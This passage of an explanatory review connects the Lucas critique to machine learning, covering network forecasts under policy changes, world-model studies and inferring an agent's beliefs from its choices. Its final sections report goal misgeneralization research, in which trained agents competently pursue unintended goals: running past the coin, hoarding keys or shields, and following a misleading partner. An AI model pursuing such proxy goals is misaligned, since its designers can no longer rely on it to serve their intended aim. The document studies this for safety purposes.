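The last three networks are the most flexible and read the past eight quarters. One of them, the transformer, is the kind of network behind today's language models. With shocks five times as large, the variables should swing about five times as widely, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 5. The flexible networks did not do much better, with errors of 3.3 to 3.8. In the 230-variable economy, which was exactly linear, their errors were about ten times those of the straight-line equation.

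The new rule in the table raised government spending from 20 to 25 per cent of output and made changes in spending last longer. In the training data, spending typically strayed only about 2 per cent from its average, so much of the networks' failure came from extrapolating far beyond the data they were trained on.

A change closer to Lucas's concerns reduced accuracy less. In another of the economies, the central bank doubled its response to inflation, which changes what households and firms expect. All five models then had errors of about 0.2, clearly worse than in familiar conditions. But the tougher policy also made the economy calmer, so it stayed within the range the networks were trained on. Similarly, changes in monetary policy shifted the fitted equations only a little in Rudebusch's artificial economies.

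### Training on more regimes

Xu then trained the same models on 5,000 quarters from a wider range of conditions, 3,000 with shocks of various sizes and 2,000 from four other policy regimes. In the economies where the new rule had led to unfamiliar conditions, errors after the rule change mostly fell by a factor of 10 to 280, and in one case by about 670. Where the new rule had made the economy calmer, the gains were small, and some of the flexible networks got worse.

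The four extra regimes included the one in the test, so the networks that made these large gains had already seen the new rule in operation. The experiment shows that a network can learn several regimes from the same amount of data, but not that it can predict a regime nobody has tried. Xu acknowledges this and leaves for later both a test on a withheld regime and a comparison with wide data from some other source.

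Xu argues that only a structural model can produce data on an untried rule. That is a real advantage, but here the simulator was correct by construction, since it generated both the training data and the test. A central bank would have to use a model that might be wrong. Chang and colleagues fitted a representative-household model that ranked tax policies in the wrong order, and a network trained on its simulations would presumably have learned the same ranking.

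### Swapping the policy rule

A network could also predict a new regime without having seen it if it learned the policy rule separately from the rest of the economy. Suppose a government pays 5 per cent interest on its debt and repays a tenth of the debt each year. The debt is then 0.95 times as large every year, and a network could learn that number from past data. If the government starts repaying a fifth, the right number becomes 0.85. A network that had instead learned

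next year's debt = 1.05 × debt − repayment

could put in the new repayment and get the right answer. Xu states this as a proposition. If a model has learned how the economy responds to the government's action, it can predict under any new rule by substituting the action that rule prescribes.

To learn the separate parts, the network needs training data from years in which the government departed from its rule. If the government has always repaid exactly a tenth of its debt, then "0.85 × debt + repayment" fits the past as well as the correct formula does, but it gives the wrong answer under the new rule.

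The larger problem is that the 1.05 may change too. Lenders who expect the government to repay faster may accept 3 per cent interest as soon as it announces the new rule. Xu notes that the proposition holds exactly only for quantities inherited from the past, such as the stock of capital. That excludes consumption, prices and interest rates, which depend on the expectations that worried Lucas.

Xu concludes that the only way to handle such variables is to solve the structural model again under the new rule. This seems too strong, because McKay and Wolf showed that data from the old regime can be enough if they contain the right announced departures from the rule. But a network's ordinary training data will rarely contain many of those departures.

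Simpler ways of adding economic structure did not help. A straight-line approximation of the true model, accurate near the economy's normal state, had an error of 0.80 under extreme shocks, about twice that of the small neural network. Xu also penalised the small network for breaking accounting rules, such as that output must equal the sum of its uses. The network already obeyed these rules in familiar conditions, and they do not cover how households plan ahead.

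### Orbits without gravity

The laws a network should have learned are easier to identify for planets than for an economy. Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse around the sun, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The ellipse is a reduced form of Newton's law, since it holds only while no body other than the sun pulls noticeably on the planet. Newton's law can also predict the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine.

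Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict a planet's next position from its past ones. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions it had not seen. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, to test whether it had learned something like Newton's law.

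A planet's mass can't be worked out from its orbit, because a light planet and a heavier one follow almost the same path around a much larger sun. So in the main version of the test, the researchers gave the network two true force values from every test orbit. Only the distance changed along an orbit, so if the force was 8 at one distance, a network using Newton's law would predict 2 at twice that distance.

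The researchers took the network's answers for five samples of solar systems and ran a program that searches for the formula that best describes a set of numbers. It returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and three did not include distance. The program found the correct law all five times when it was run on the answers of a very simple method, which was given the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the answers from the two most similar cases. The network's formulas, full of sines and cosines, show that its answers followed no single law. They shouldn't be taken as what the network computes, because the program always returns a formula.

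An experiment with the board game Othello in the same paper suggests why. The researchers trained several networks to predict legal moves almost perfectly, then trained one further to reproduce the board. It often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on its wrong board were frequently the same as on the real one. It seems to have kept only as much information about the board as it needed to predict legal moves. The manager in Marschak's example could likewise do without separate figures for demand and cost as long as the tax stayed the same.

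The orbit experiment tests whether a network can reuse what it has learned for another task. The solar systems don't change, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the network would predict if they did. Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 a small version of the force task without telling them that the numbers were forces, and most of the results were poor. Much stronger models have appeared since then.

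### A network that represents the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the transformer failed because of how it received the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label, so the network started training with no information about which positions were close together. After training, a simple formula could recover the true coordinate from the network's internal labels only roughly. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly calculate forces. More data helped, but each increase helped less than the last.

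Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors to the past positions during training, so the network learned to correct its own mistakes. This gave better predictions than sorting the coordinates into bins, for every amount of data they tried. They then varied how many past positions the network could see, and looked for physical quantities in its internal activity. They scored each search from 0 to 1, where 1 means a simple formula recovers the quantity perfectly.

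| Past positions the network can see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

When given a long history of positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would have done, but when given only two positions it has to compute the force. So a transformer can represent Newton's force without anyone programming the law into it, provided that someone who already knows the law chooses a suitable length of history.

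The network with the longer history also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. Someone choosing between the networks by accuracy on familiar orbits would pick the one that represents the force less well. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in unfamiliar conditions, but they did not test this.

In the training data every sun has the same mass, so two positions are enough to predict the next. If the sun's mass doubled, the force at each distance would double too, but the network could not detect the change from two positions and would presumably go on using the old force. The sun's original mass is built into what the network learned, as the tax is built into Marschak's profit curve.

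### Wrong turns in Manhattan

In an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did change the conditions a network had to work in. They turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of directions, such as "north, north, east", and trained transformers to predict the next direction given the start and destination. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One network, trained only on shortest routes, produced the shortest possible route for 97 per cent of journeys it had not seen.

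The researchers then forced the network to make occasional turns it had not chosen, as a driver must when a street is closed. The map stayed the same, and every forced turn was legal and left a way to reach the destination.

| Chance of a forced turn at each step | Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
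| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The routes in the network's training data had about 40 steps on average. With a 1 per cent chance of a forced turn at each step, about a third of routes that long would include one, and about a third of the routes failed. A single forced turn was apparently enough to make most routes fail. The network was trained on shortest routes, which never go off course, so it had no examples of how to recover.

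The other network in the table was trained on random walks through the city, which include all sorts of odd turns, and it handled forced turns very well. This is good evidence that wide coverage can replace explicit structure, but the comparison isn't clean because this network also had about 17 times as many parameters and 31 times as many training routes.

The network's knowledge of the city was still patchy. When two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, it should have allowed the same continuations after both, but it did so only about half the time. The researchers also reconstructed the map that its directions implied and found streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. A program with a real map would deal with a closed street by deleting it and searching again, but neither network has an entry for the street to delete.

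### Whether coverage is enough

Lopez-Paz (2026) argues in *Against All Likelihood* that any system in use will meet situations its training data did not cover, because the world keeps producing new ones. This is a reply to a version of the "scaling hypothesis", on which a company might simply collect data from every kind of situation if wide training data can make a network robust without a coherent world model. Lopez-Paz would prefer systems to learn relationships that stay the same across situations, which nothing in ordinary training favours.

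For example, a restaurant manager estimates how many people came to dinner from the number of bookings and a rough count of dirty plates. Because of no-shows and walk-ins, the bookings are typically wrong by 30 people, while the plate count is typically wrong by 10. The best estimate gives the plates a weight of 0.9 and the bookings 0.1, and is typically wrong by 9.5. Then the restaurant makes everyone book and pay in advance, and the bookings become accurate to within 1 person. The old formula still gives the bookings a weight of only 0.1, so it is typically wrong by about 9.

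Bookings alone would have given a sound estimate in both periods, because diners come from bookings in the same way throughout and only the size of the error changes. But a manager who used bookings alone would have been wrong by 30 in the first period, and someone who expects no change would not want to accept that error in order to rely on an invariant relationship.

Lopez-Paz concedes there is only limited evidence that a well-known method for training networks this way does better than ordinary training. Training on data from more situations has worked better, at least in the street and economy experiments, but the data have to cover the right situations. In Xu's economy with firms entering and leaving the market, training on a wider range of situations raised the transformer's prediction error under extreme shocks from 3.9 to 5.2.

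### Changes the network cannot see

Wide coverage also fails when the network's inputs don't show which situation the consumer is in. Lucas's consumer, for example, spends 45 dollars more a year after a single payment of 1,000 dollars, but 900 dollars more a year if promised 1,000 every year. A network whose only input is this year's income can't distinguish the two cases. If half of its training examples are of each kind, its best prediction is 472.50 dollars, which is wrong in both cases. More examples won't help, but adding the text of the government's announcement to the inputs would.

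*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) studies this problem. Some variables are missing from the text, such as who wrote it. Others are in the text but get lost when the model turns the words into numbers.

The usual way to predict how a model will do in new conditions is to give more weight to the old test cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of routine maths problems and 50 per cent of those that need an unusual idea. On a test with 80 per cent routine problems, it scores 82 per cent. If only 20 per cent of the problems on the next test are routine, the score should fall to 58 per cent. But if the comparison doesn't distinguish routine problems from unusual ones, the two tests look alike and the forecast stays at 82 per cent.

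Lin and colleagues found errors in this direction when they tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on altered versions of competition problems it had probably seen in training. The weighted forecast was too optimistic when the alterations were superficial, and more so when they changed the logic of the problem.

They also derived a limit on how badly a model could perform. The limit depends on how strongly the hidden variables affect the results and how much they differ between the old and new conditions, which can't be learned from the data. A researcher can make a rough estimate by hiding a variable they have measured and seeing how much difference it makes. Training a model to do well in this worst case improved its predictions on two real datasets. In one, the model learned to rate how positive a sentence sounded from sentences whose writers meant them positively, then had to rate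 ones meant negatively. Assuming too much hidden influence made its predictions worse again.

The limit holds only if every case under the new conditions could also have occurred under the old ones, even if rarely, and would still lead to the same result. It would cover a return to an earlier policy if the old data include that period, but not a policy that nobody has tried.

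## Predicting an agent from the beliefs its behaviour suggests

Lucas used people's goals and beliefs to predict how they would behave under a new policy. Researchers can try the same with an AI system whose internal workings nobody understands. They can describe it as if it had certain goals and beliefs, much as Friedman described leaves as if they sought sunlight, and use the description to predict its choices in new conditions.

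Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates in winter as if it believed that low temperatures make food scarce. Someone who accepts this description has some idea of what bears will do as the climate warms. The researchers worked out how far one can trust such predictions when the only evidence is past behaviour.

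### Seeing smoke and making smoke

They used *causal models*, which list the mechanisms of a system. For each variable, the model gives a rule that produces its value from other variables and hidden factors.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses smoke and fire to explain the difference between observing and intervening. Someone who sees smoke has reason to expect a fire, but someone who makes smoke with a smoke machine does not. Suppose there is a fire on 1 day in 100, and on half of the days with smoke there is also a fire. Then

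P(fire | smoke) = 0.5, but P(fire | do(smoke)) = 0.01.

The do() marks an intervention, here making smoke without affecting what causes fires. Haavelmo's banks needed the second kind of probability to predict the effect of setting the interest rate, but their records only contained the first kind.

### Two sets of beliefs behind the same choices

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI system gives patients either treatment 0 or treatment 1 and aims to cure as many as possible. Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Two of the types have good blood pressure. Treatment 0 cures 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 cures 60 per cent, so the AI prefers treatment 1.

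The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows two causal models that the AI's choices might reflect.

| Patient type | Normal blood pressure | Treatment that works without the second drug (both models) | With the second drug, model A | With the second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
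| 2 | poor | 1 | neither | 0 |
| 3 | poor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | good | both | both | both |
| 5 | poor | neither | 1 | 0 |
| Cured by treatment 0 | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Cured by treatment 1 | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The models agree about every patient in the old conditions, so no amount of data on either treatment could distinguish them. With the second drug, an AI that acts on model A keeps giving treatment 1, while an AI that acts on model B switches to treatment 0. The models differ only about types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has ever seen those patients with good blood pressure.

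The example assumes that the AI is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each treatment match the true effects in the conditions it has experienced. This resembles rational expectations but is weaker. Lucas's consumers also know the probabilities that will hold under the new policy, whereas a grounded AI may be wrong about any conditions it has not experienced.

Bellot and colleagues say that their causal models represent the AI's decisions mathematically and are not claims about its cognitive architecture. An AI that acts on model B makes the choices that would be best if model B were correct, but it need not contain anything resembling the table.

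### Ruling out a decision

The data still narrow down what the AI might do. Types 1 and 4 already have good blood pressure, so the second drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 cures both types and treatment 0 cures only type 4, so treatment 1 is ahead by 20 percentage points. The other 60 per cent of patients could all recover with treatment 0 and none with treatment 1, or the other way round. So the AI may believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better. In Model B, treatment 1 is 40 points worse.

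An observer can be sure that the AI will not choose treatment 0 only if treatment 1 would win even in the worst case. That requires

P₁(good pressure and cured) > P₀(good pressure and cured) + P₀(poor pressure),

where P₁ and P₀ are the frequencies in the old data under each treatment. The left side is the success rate of treatment 1 if it fails for everyone whose response to the change is unknown. The right side is the success rate of treatment 0 if it works for all of them. In the example, 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. Reversing the treatments gives 0.2 against 0.4 + 0.6, so treatment 1 is possible too.

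Suppose instead that 80 per cent of patients already had good blood pressure, and that 70 per cent of all patients had good pressure and recovered under treatment 1, compared with 30 per cent under treatment 0. Then 0.7 is greater than 0.3 plus 0.2, the share of patients without good pressure, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. When the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the observer can rule out a treatment this way only if more than half of patients have good pressure. In the original example only 40 per cent did, so no results from the old conditions could have ruled out either treatment.

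Bellot and colleagues call an AI *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all but one. These are the same when there are two treatments, but with ten, weak predictability might only mean that the AI will avoid one especially bad treatment. That could still be the assurance a hospital needs. The condition is exact, because whenever it fails, two sets of beliefs fit all the data but lead to different choices. If the AI knows something about each patient before choosing, a longer version of the condition applies to each situation separately.

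An assumption about mechanisms can help where more data of the same kind would not. Suppose the AI assumes that patients on the second drug respond like patients whose pressure was good without it. Treatment 1 cures all of those patients and treatment 0 cures half of them, so the AI will stay with treatment 1. But neither model in the table satisfies this assumption, and justifying it would take medical knowledge.

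### Weaker assumptions

A real AI's beliefs about its own experience will be somewhat wrong, and it may pursue a goal slightly different from what its designers measure. Bellot and colleagues recalculated the range for such cases. The table shows how much better or worse the AI might think treatment 1 is than treatment 0.

| Assumption | Possible lead of treatment 1, in percentage points |
|---|---|
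| The AI's beliefs match the old data exactly | −40 to +80 |
| Its beliefs may differ from the data by up to 10 points in total | −55 to +88 |
| It uses its own idea of health, which covers at least 90% of cured patients | −64 to +82 |
| It moves to a population where 90% have good pressure, for unknown reasons | −55 to +100 |
| It knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what | −100 to +100 |

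Small departures from the ideal assumptions widen the range only moderately. In the last row, however, the old data provide no information about what the AI will choose, and Bellot and colleagues prove that this is true whatever the data are. Lucas had reached a similar conclusion about governments that change policy without explanation.

Some beliefs can't be inferred from behaviour even when conditions don't change. A hospital might ask whether its AI regards a decision as fair, in the sense that the patient would have done equally well if they had been of a different sex or ethnic group. An observer can never tell from the AI's behaviour that it believes a decision is unfair in this sense, or that it believes the decision is nearly fair. Beliefs about harm are a little easier to infer. From the cure rates of 40 and 60 per cent alone, an observer can conclude that the AI believes at most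 40 per cent of patients would have recovered with treatment 0 but not with treatment 1.

### Finding beliefs from the point where choices switch

So far the observer has seen the AI in only one set of conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, instead studied an agent that does well under a very large set of interventions. They proved that such an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices.

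The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The observer knows the agent's utility function, which gives its score for each decision in each state of the environment.
- The agent's decision affects its score directly and does not change the environment, as when a doctor's diagnosis leaves the disease as it was.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so the agent can't succeed by always doing the same thing.
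- The agent knows which intervention is in force, and its *regret*, the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best possible, never exceeds a fixed limit.

A simulated clinic illustrates the proof. Some patients have diabetes and some have an infected wound, but the agent can't see either condition. It gets 1 point for choosing treatment 1 for an infected wound or treatment 0 for a clean one.

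The experimenter removes everyone's diabetes, infects a random share of the wounds, and tells the agent how large that share is. A perfect agent gives treatment 0 when the share is small and switches to treatment 1 when half of all wounds are infected. Suppose it switches when the experimenter infects 37.5 per cent. The other 62.5 per cent of patients must then include the missing 12.5 points, which is a fifth of them. So

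P(infection | do(no diabetes)) = 0.2.

Next, the experimenter gives everyone diabetes. The agent now switches when the experimenter infects a sixth of the wounds, so by the same reasoning 40 per cent of people with diabetes would get an infection even if the experimenter did not infect them. Finally, the experimenter leaves diabetes alone, and the agent switches when the experimenter infects a third of the wounds. That implies a normal infection rate of 25 per cent, so a quarter of patients must have diabetes if nothing else links the two conditions. The observer now has a complete causal model of the clinic without having asked the agent for a probability.

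An imperfect agent has a less precise switching point. With a regret of up to 0.05 points, it might switch when anywhere between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent of wounds are infected. The observer's estimates would then be between 16 and 24 per cent without diabetes and between 37 and 43 per cent with it. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still tell that diabetes raises the risk. If the true figures were 20 and 22 per cent, the observer could not tell. When the regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it. The recovered model may also leave out weak causal links.

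Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. Even when they allowed the agent a regret of up to 30 per cent of the normal difference in value between its two decisions, the method identified the cause about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the agents were simulations designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment doesn't show that any trained AI system satisfies them.

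Levine uses a thermostat as an example of a system without such a model. If someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool a room that is already too cold. A thermostat keeps a room warm only as long as the equipment around it stays the same. An agent that still succeeded after such changes would have to keep track of what each piece of equipment does.

### Agents whose actions change their surroundings

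The 2024 theorem does not cover a robot that moves around a building, because the robot's actions change the conditions that determine whether it succeeds. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for such agents. The agent has to pursue many different goals in one environment, which it can see completely, instead of facing many interventions.

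Some of these goals can be met in more than one way. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the robot is good at its job, the option it sets off to try is probably the one more likely to succeed.

More elaborate goals can reveal exact probabilities. Suppose a lever works 30 per cent of the time. The robot can meet its goal either by pressing a green button and then having the lever work at most k times in 100 pulls, or by pressing a red button and then having it work more than k times. A capable robot presses red when k is 10 and green when k is 50, switching at around 30. Its first press shows whether it expects the lever to work more than k times, and the value of k at which it switches shows the probability it assigns to the lever working.

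Richens and colleagues proved that the error in a probability P recovered in this way is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent can fall short of the best possible. If δ is 0.5, it succeeds at least half as often as the best agent could. For the lever, with n at 101, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one with δ at 0.5. So even an agent that often fails must know a lot about its environment if it can handle very long tasks. In the experiments, the recovered models became more accurate as agents learned to handle longer goals, and were accurate even for agents that strongly violated the theorem's assumption about competence.

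The bound is much less informative for rare events. If an event happens 1 time in 1,000, the error for the same perfect agent could be more than four times that probability. The agent may therefore never have learned that the event can happen, which matters if the event is an accident.

The length of the goals matters because an agent that only has to get the right result from its next action needs to know only which action is most likely to work. It would choose the same one whether two actions had chances of success of 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover a useful model from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect.

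Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. The proof requires the agent to succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent, because otherwise it could toss a coin between the two options each time and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that, for agents that don't choose at random, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough to recover the model, a much smaller set of goals than the original theorem required.

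As Cifuentes points out, the result for partial observation is strange because it applies even to an agent that can't see anything. A blind robot can achieve the goal with the lever by pressing one of the buttons and then wandering at random, since it will eventually come across the lever 100 times. It only has to decide which button to press, and for that it needs to know how often the lever works. Wandering is good enough only because the goals have no time limit, and the theorem might fail if they had one. The theorem does fail if the goals concern what the robot observes and not what actually happens. A blind robot's observations are the same whatever the lever does, so it can do perfectly well without knowing anything about the lever.

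### What the theorems leave open

The proofs establish that a capable agent's choices contain enough information to calculate the model. They don't imply that researchers would find a map or a causal diagram inside the agent, though the papers' titles could suggest this. Levine stresses that the theorems don't establish how, or whether, the agent represents the model. A list of the right treatment for every intervention in the clinic would satisfy the first theorem. The entries would change from treatment 0 to treatment 1 at 37.5 per cent, but the infection rate of 20 per cent would not appear in the list.

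The observer also has to know what the agent wants. An agent that believes wounds never become infected on their own, but values treating an infection correctly 5/3 times as much as treating a clean wound correctly, would also switch at 37.5 per cent. An observer who assumed equal values would wrongly conclude that the agent believes the infection rate is 20 per cent.

The first theorem requires the agent to do well under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, and no existing system is known to be that robust. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that handles fewer changes must still have learned part of the causal model, but they did not prove this. The observer also needs to know exactly how the agent would respond to an unlimited number of questions. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments would be needed if each one revealed only a single choice.

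The theorems also don't show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. If the hospital's AI has only seen patients without the second drug, its data fit models A and B equally well. It might happen to act on the right one, but its data can't guarantee that. The taxi network trained only on shortest routes had a similar problem with wrong turns.

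### Testing beliefs by mixing conditions

Together, these results suggest that the hospital should test its AI by changing the conditions a little at a time, since more tests under the old conditions can't show whether the AI acts on model A or model B. For example, the hospital could simulate a group of patients, some of whom take the second drug, and tell the AI how many take it but not which ones.

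Without the second drug, the AI believes that treatment 1 is 20 points better. Under model B, it believes that treatment 1 is 40 points worse for patients who take the drug. It should therefore switch to treatment 0 when a third of patients take it, because

2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 40 = 0.

If the AI believed that treatment 1 was only 10 points worse with the drug, it would switch at two thirds. If it acts on model A, it will never switch. So the switching point measures how strong the AI's belief is, while a single test in which everyone takes the drug would show only which treatment it prefers.

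This test still depends on knowing what the AI is trying to achieve, and it measures a belief about one change the hospital thought of in advance. Bellot and colleagues prove that tests under several changes can narrow the range of possible choices under a combination of them. For example, if a new drug will affect both blood pressure and sleep, a trial that changes only sleep can help predict what the AI will do. Such tests can't narrow the range for a change that the observer can't describe.

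An observer with a complete causal model can also calculate the best decisions for any other objective in the same environment. In the clinic, the observer could use the recovered infection rates to work out which patients to treat first if antibiotics ran short. An agent that has learned the model could in principle make those decisions too, but whether it does depends on its goals.

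## The CoinRun agent: separating goals from capabilities

An agent can learn how its environment works and still pursue an aim that its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known demonstration, using a computer game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of a level, has to get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. It learns by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely.

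*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. Every level was different, but the coin always lay at the far right. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on such levels, then tested it on levels where the coin lay in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

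This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained system stays competent in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. An agent that froze or ran into every monster would also have failed, but for lack of skill. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

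Counting coins is a poor way to detect the problem, because an agent that runs to the right often touches the coin by accident. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the original experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralization and describes the agent as ignoring the coin. The agent probably did ignore the coin when choosing where to go, though such an agent can still get it in more than half of the levels.

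Failures became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. They also tried three variants in which the agent had to find its way through a maze.

| Rewarded in training | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a piece of cheese, always in the top right corner | The cheese could be anywhere | Went to the corner |
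| Reaching a yellow diagonal line | The maze held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
| Opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | There were twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest |

In the third maze, keys gave no reward by themselves, but in training the agent had always needed more of them. The agent's choice in the second maze is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered.

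The CoinRun agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimate was highest at the wall that ends each level, and a coin made no noticeable difference to it. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept running right, away from the place the critic rated highest. So the actor behaved as if its goal were to move right, while the critic's estimates favoured the wall, and neither was directed at the coin.

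### Shields and a bad guide

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. An agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, learned to collect shields. In 200-step games it often destroyed all the monsters early and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step games had experienced periods without monsters, and it played almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

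In another example from Shah and colleagues, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. During training, a partner often showed it the right order, and the agent learned to follow. When they gave it a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed and did far worse than it would have by moving at random, even though it could observe every penalty. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability.

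### Goal, capabilities and situation

These researchers implicitly use a structural model of an agent:

behaviour = f(goal, capabilities, situation).

The agent's goal and capabilities are meant to stay fixed when the situation changes, as demand and cost did when the government changed the tax on Marschak's firm. Someone who knew the goal and capabilities could predict what the agent would do after the coin moved. Watching the agent in the original training levels would not show which goal it has, because "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" lead to the same moves when the coin is at that end.

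Langosco and colleagues give one of the three main definitions of goal misgeneralization. They compare two explanations of an agent's path, that it is pursuing a goal or that it is following an arbitrary list of moves. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward but its path is more likely under the first explanation. They tested the method in a grid small enough to list every possible goal. For a path that led competently to the goal's old position, the method gave a 99.99 per cent probability that the agent was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck after its starting point moved, the probability was about 7 per cent. They admit that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

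Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the task well after a little extra training. Its behaviour must also fit some other goal. The agent doesn't need to contain a representation of that goal, only to act as if it were pursuing it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which is about training AI systems to report honestly what they know, formally defines misgeneralization. It calls a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if the same policies are best for both in every training condition. An agent misgeneralizes if it does as well as possible at the intended goal in training, but in new conditions does as well as possible at another goal and very badly at the intended one.

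They then prove that a training method may produce such an agent if the training environment doesn't distinguish between two goals that later require different behaviour, and if the method could produce any agent that does perfectly in training. The proof is that an agent with the wrong goal also does perfectly in training, so its results give no reason to reject it. The theorem shows only that this is possible, and how likely it is depends on which goals the training method tends to favour.

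### Four explanations of going right

Even a test with the coin moved doesn't settle what the agent's goal is. Suppose the agent can only go left or right, and it goes right both in training, when the coin is on the right, and in the test, when the coin is on the left. The *planner* in the table is whatever turns a goal into actions.

| Goal | Planner | Coin on the right | Coin on the left | Coin on the left, after someone installs a perfect planner |
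|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the right end | Chooses the best action | right | right | right |
| Get the coin | Goes where the coin used to be | right | right | left |
| Stay away from the right end | Chooses the worst action | right | right | left |
| None | Always goes right | right | right | either |

All four explanations fit everything the agent has done, but they predict different behaviour if its planning improves. Developers improve planning when they make a system more capable.

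Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved the general result. They were studying how to learn what people want from what they do, but the proof applies to any agent. For any behaviour and any goal, there is a planner that turns that goal into that behaviour, since the planner can ignore the goal. More observations cannot identify the goal, because the result holds even for someone who knows what the agent would do in every situation. This is worse than the problem with the hospital's AI, where a trial with the second drug would have shown which model it was acting on.

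Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify an agent's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes an explanation out. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. One can turn that description into an explanation with very little extra code, by saying that the agent has no goal and just behaves like this, or that its goal is to do exactly what it does. An explanation with a real goal and realistic mistakes has to describe the mistakes too, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a strict proof, that for people it will be longer. They did prove that reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the first and third rows, gives an explanation of about the same length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a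 goal from its opposite.

People still agree quite often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The three definitions of goal misgeneralization make a similar assumption, that an agent is good at pursuing whatever it pursues, which rules out the last three rows of the table. This is reasonable for an agent that dodges monsters expertly, but someone who thinks the agent wants the coin and has a bad habit could reject it without contradicting the data.

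### Predicting the goal from the training

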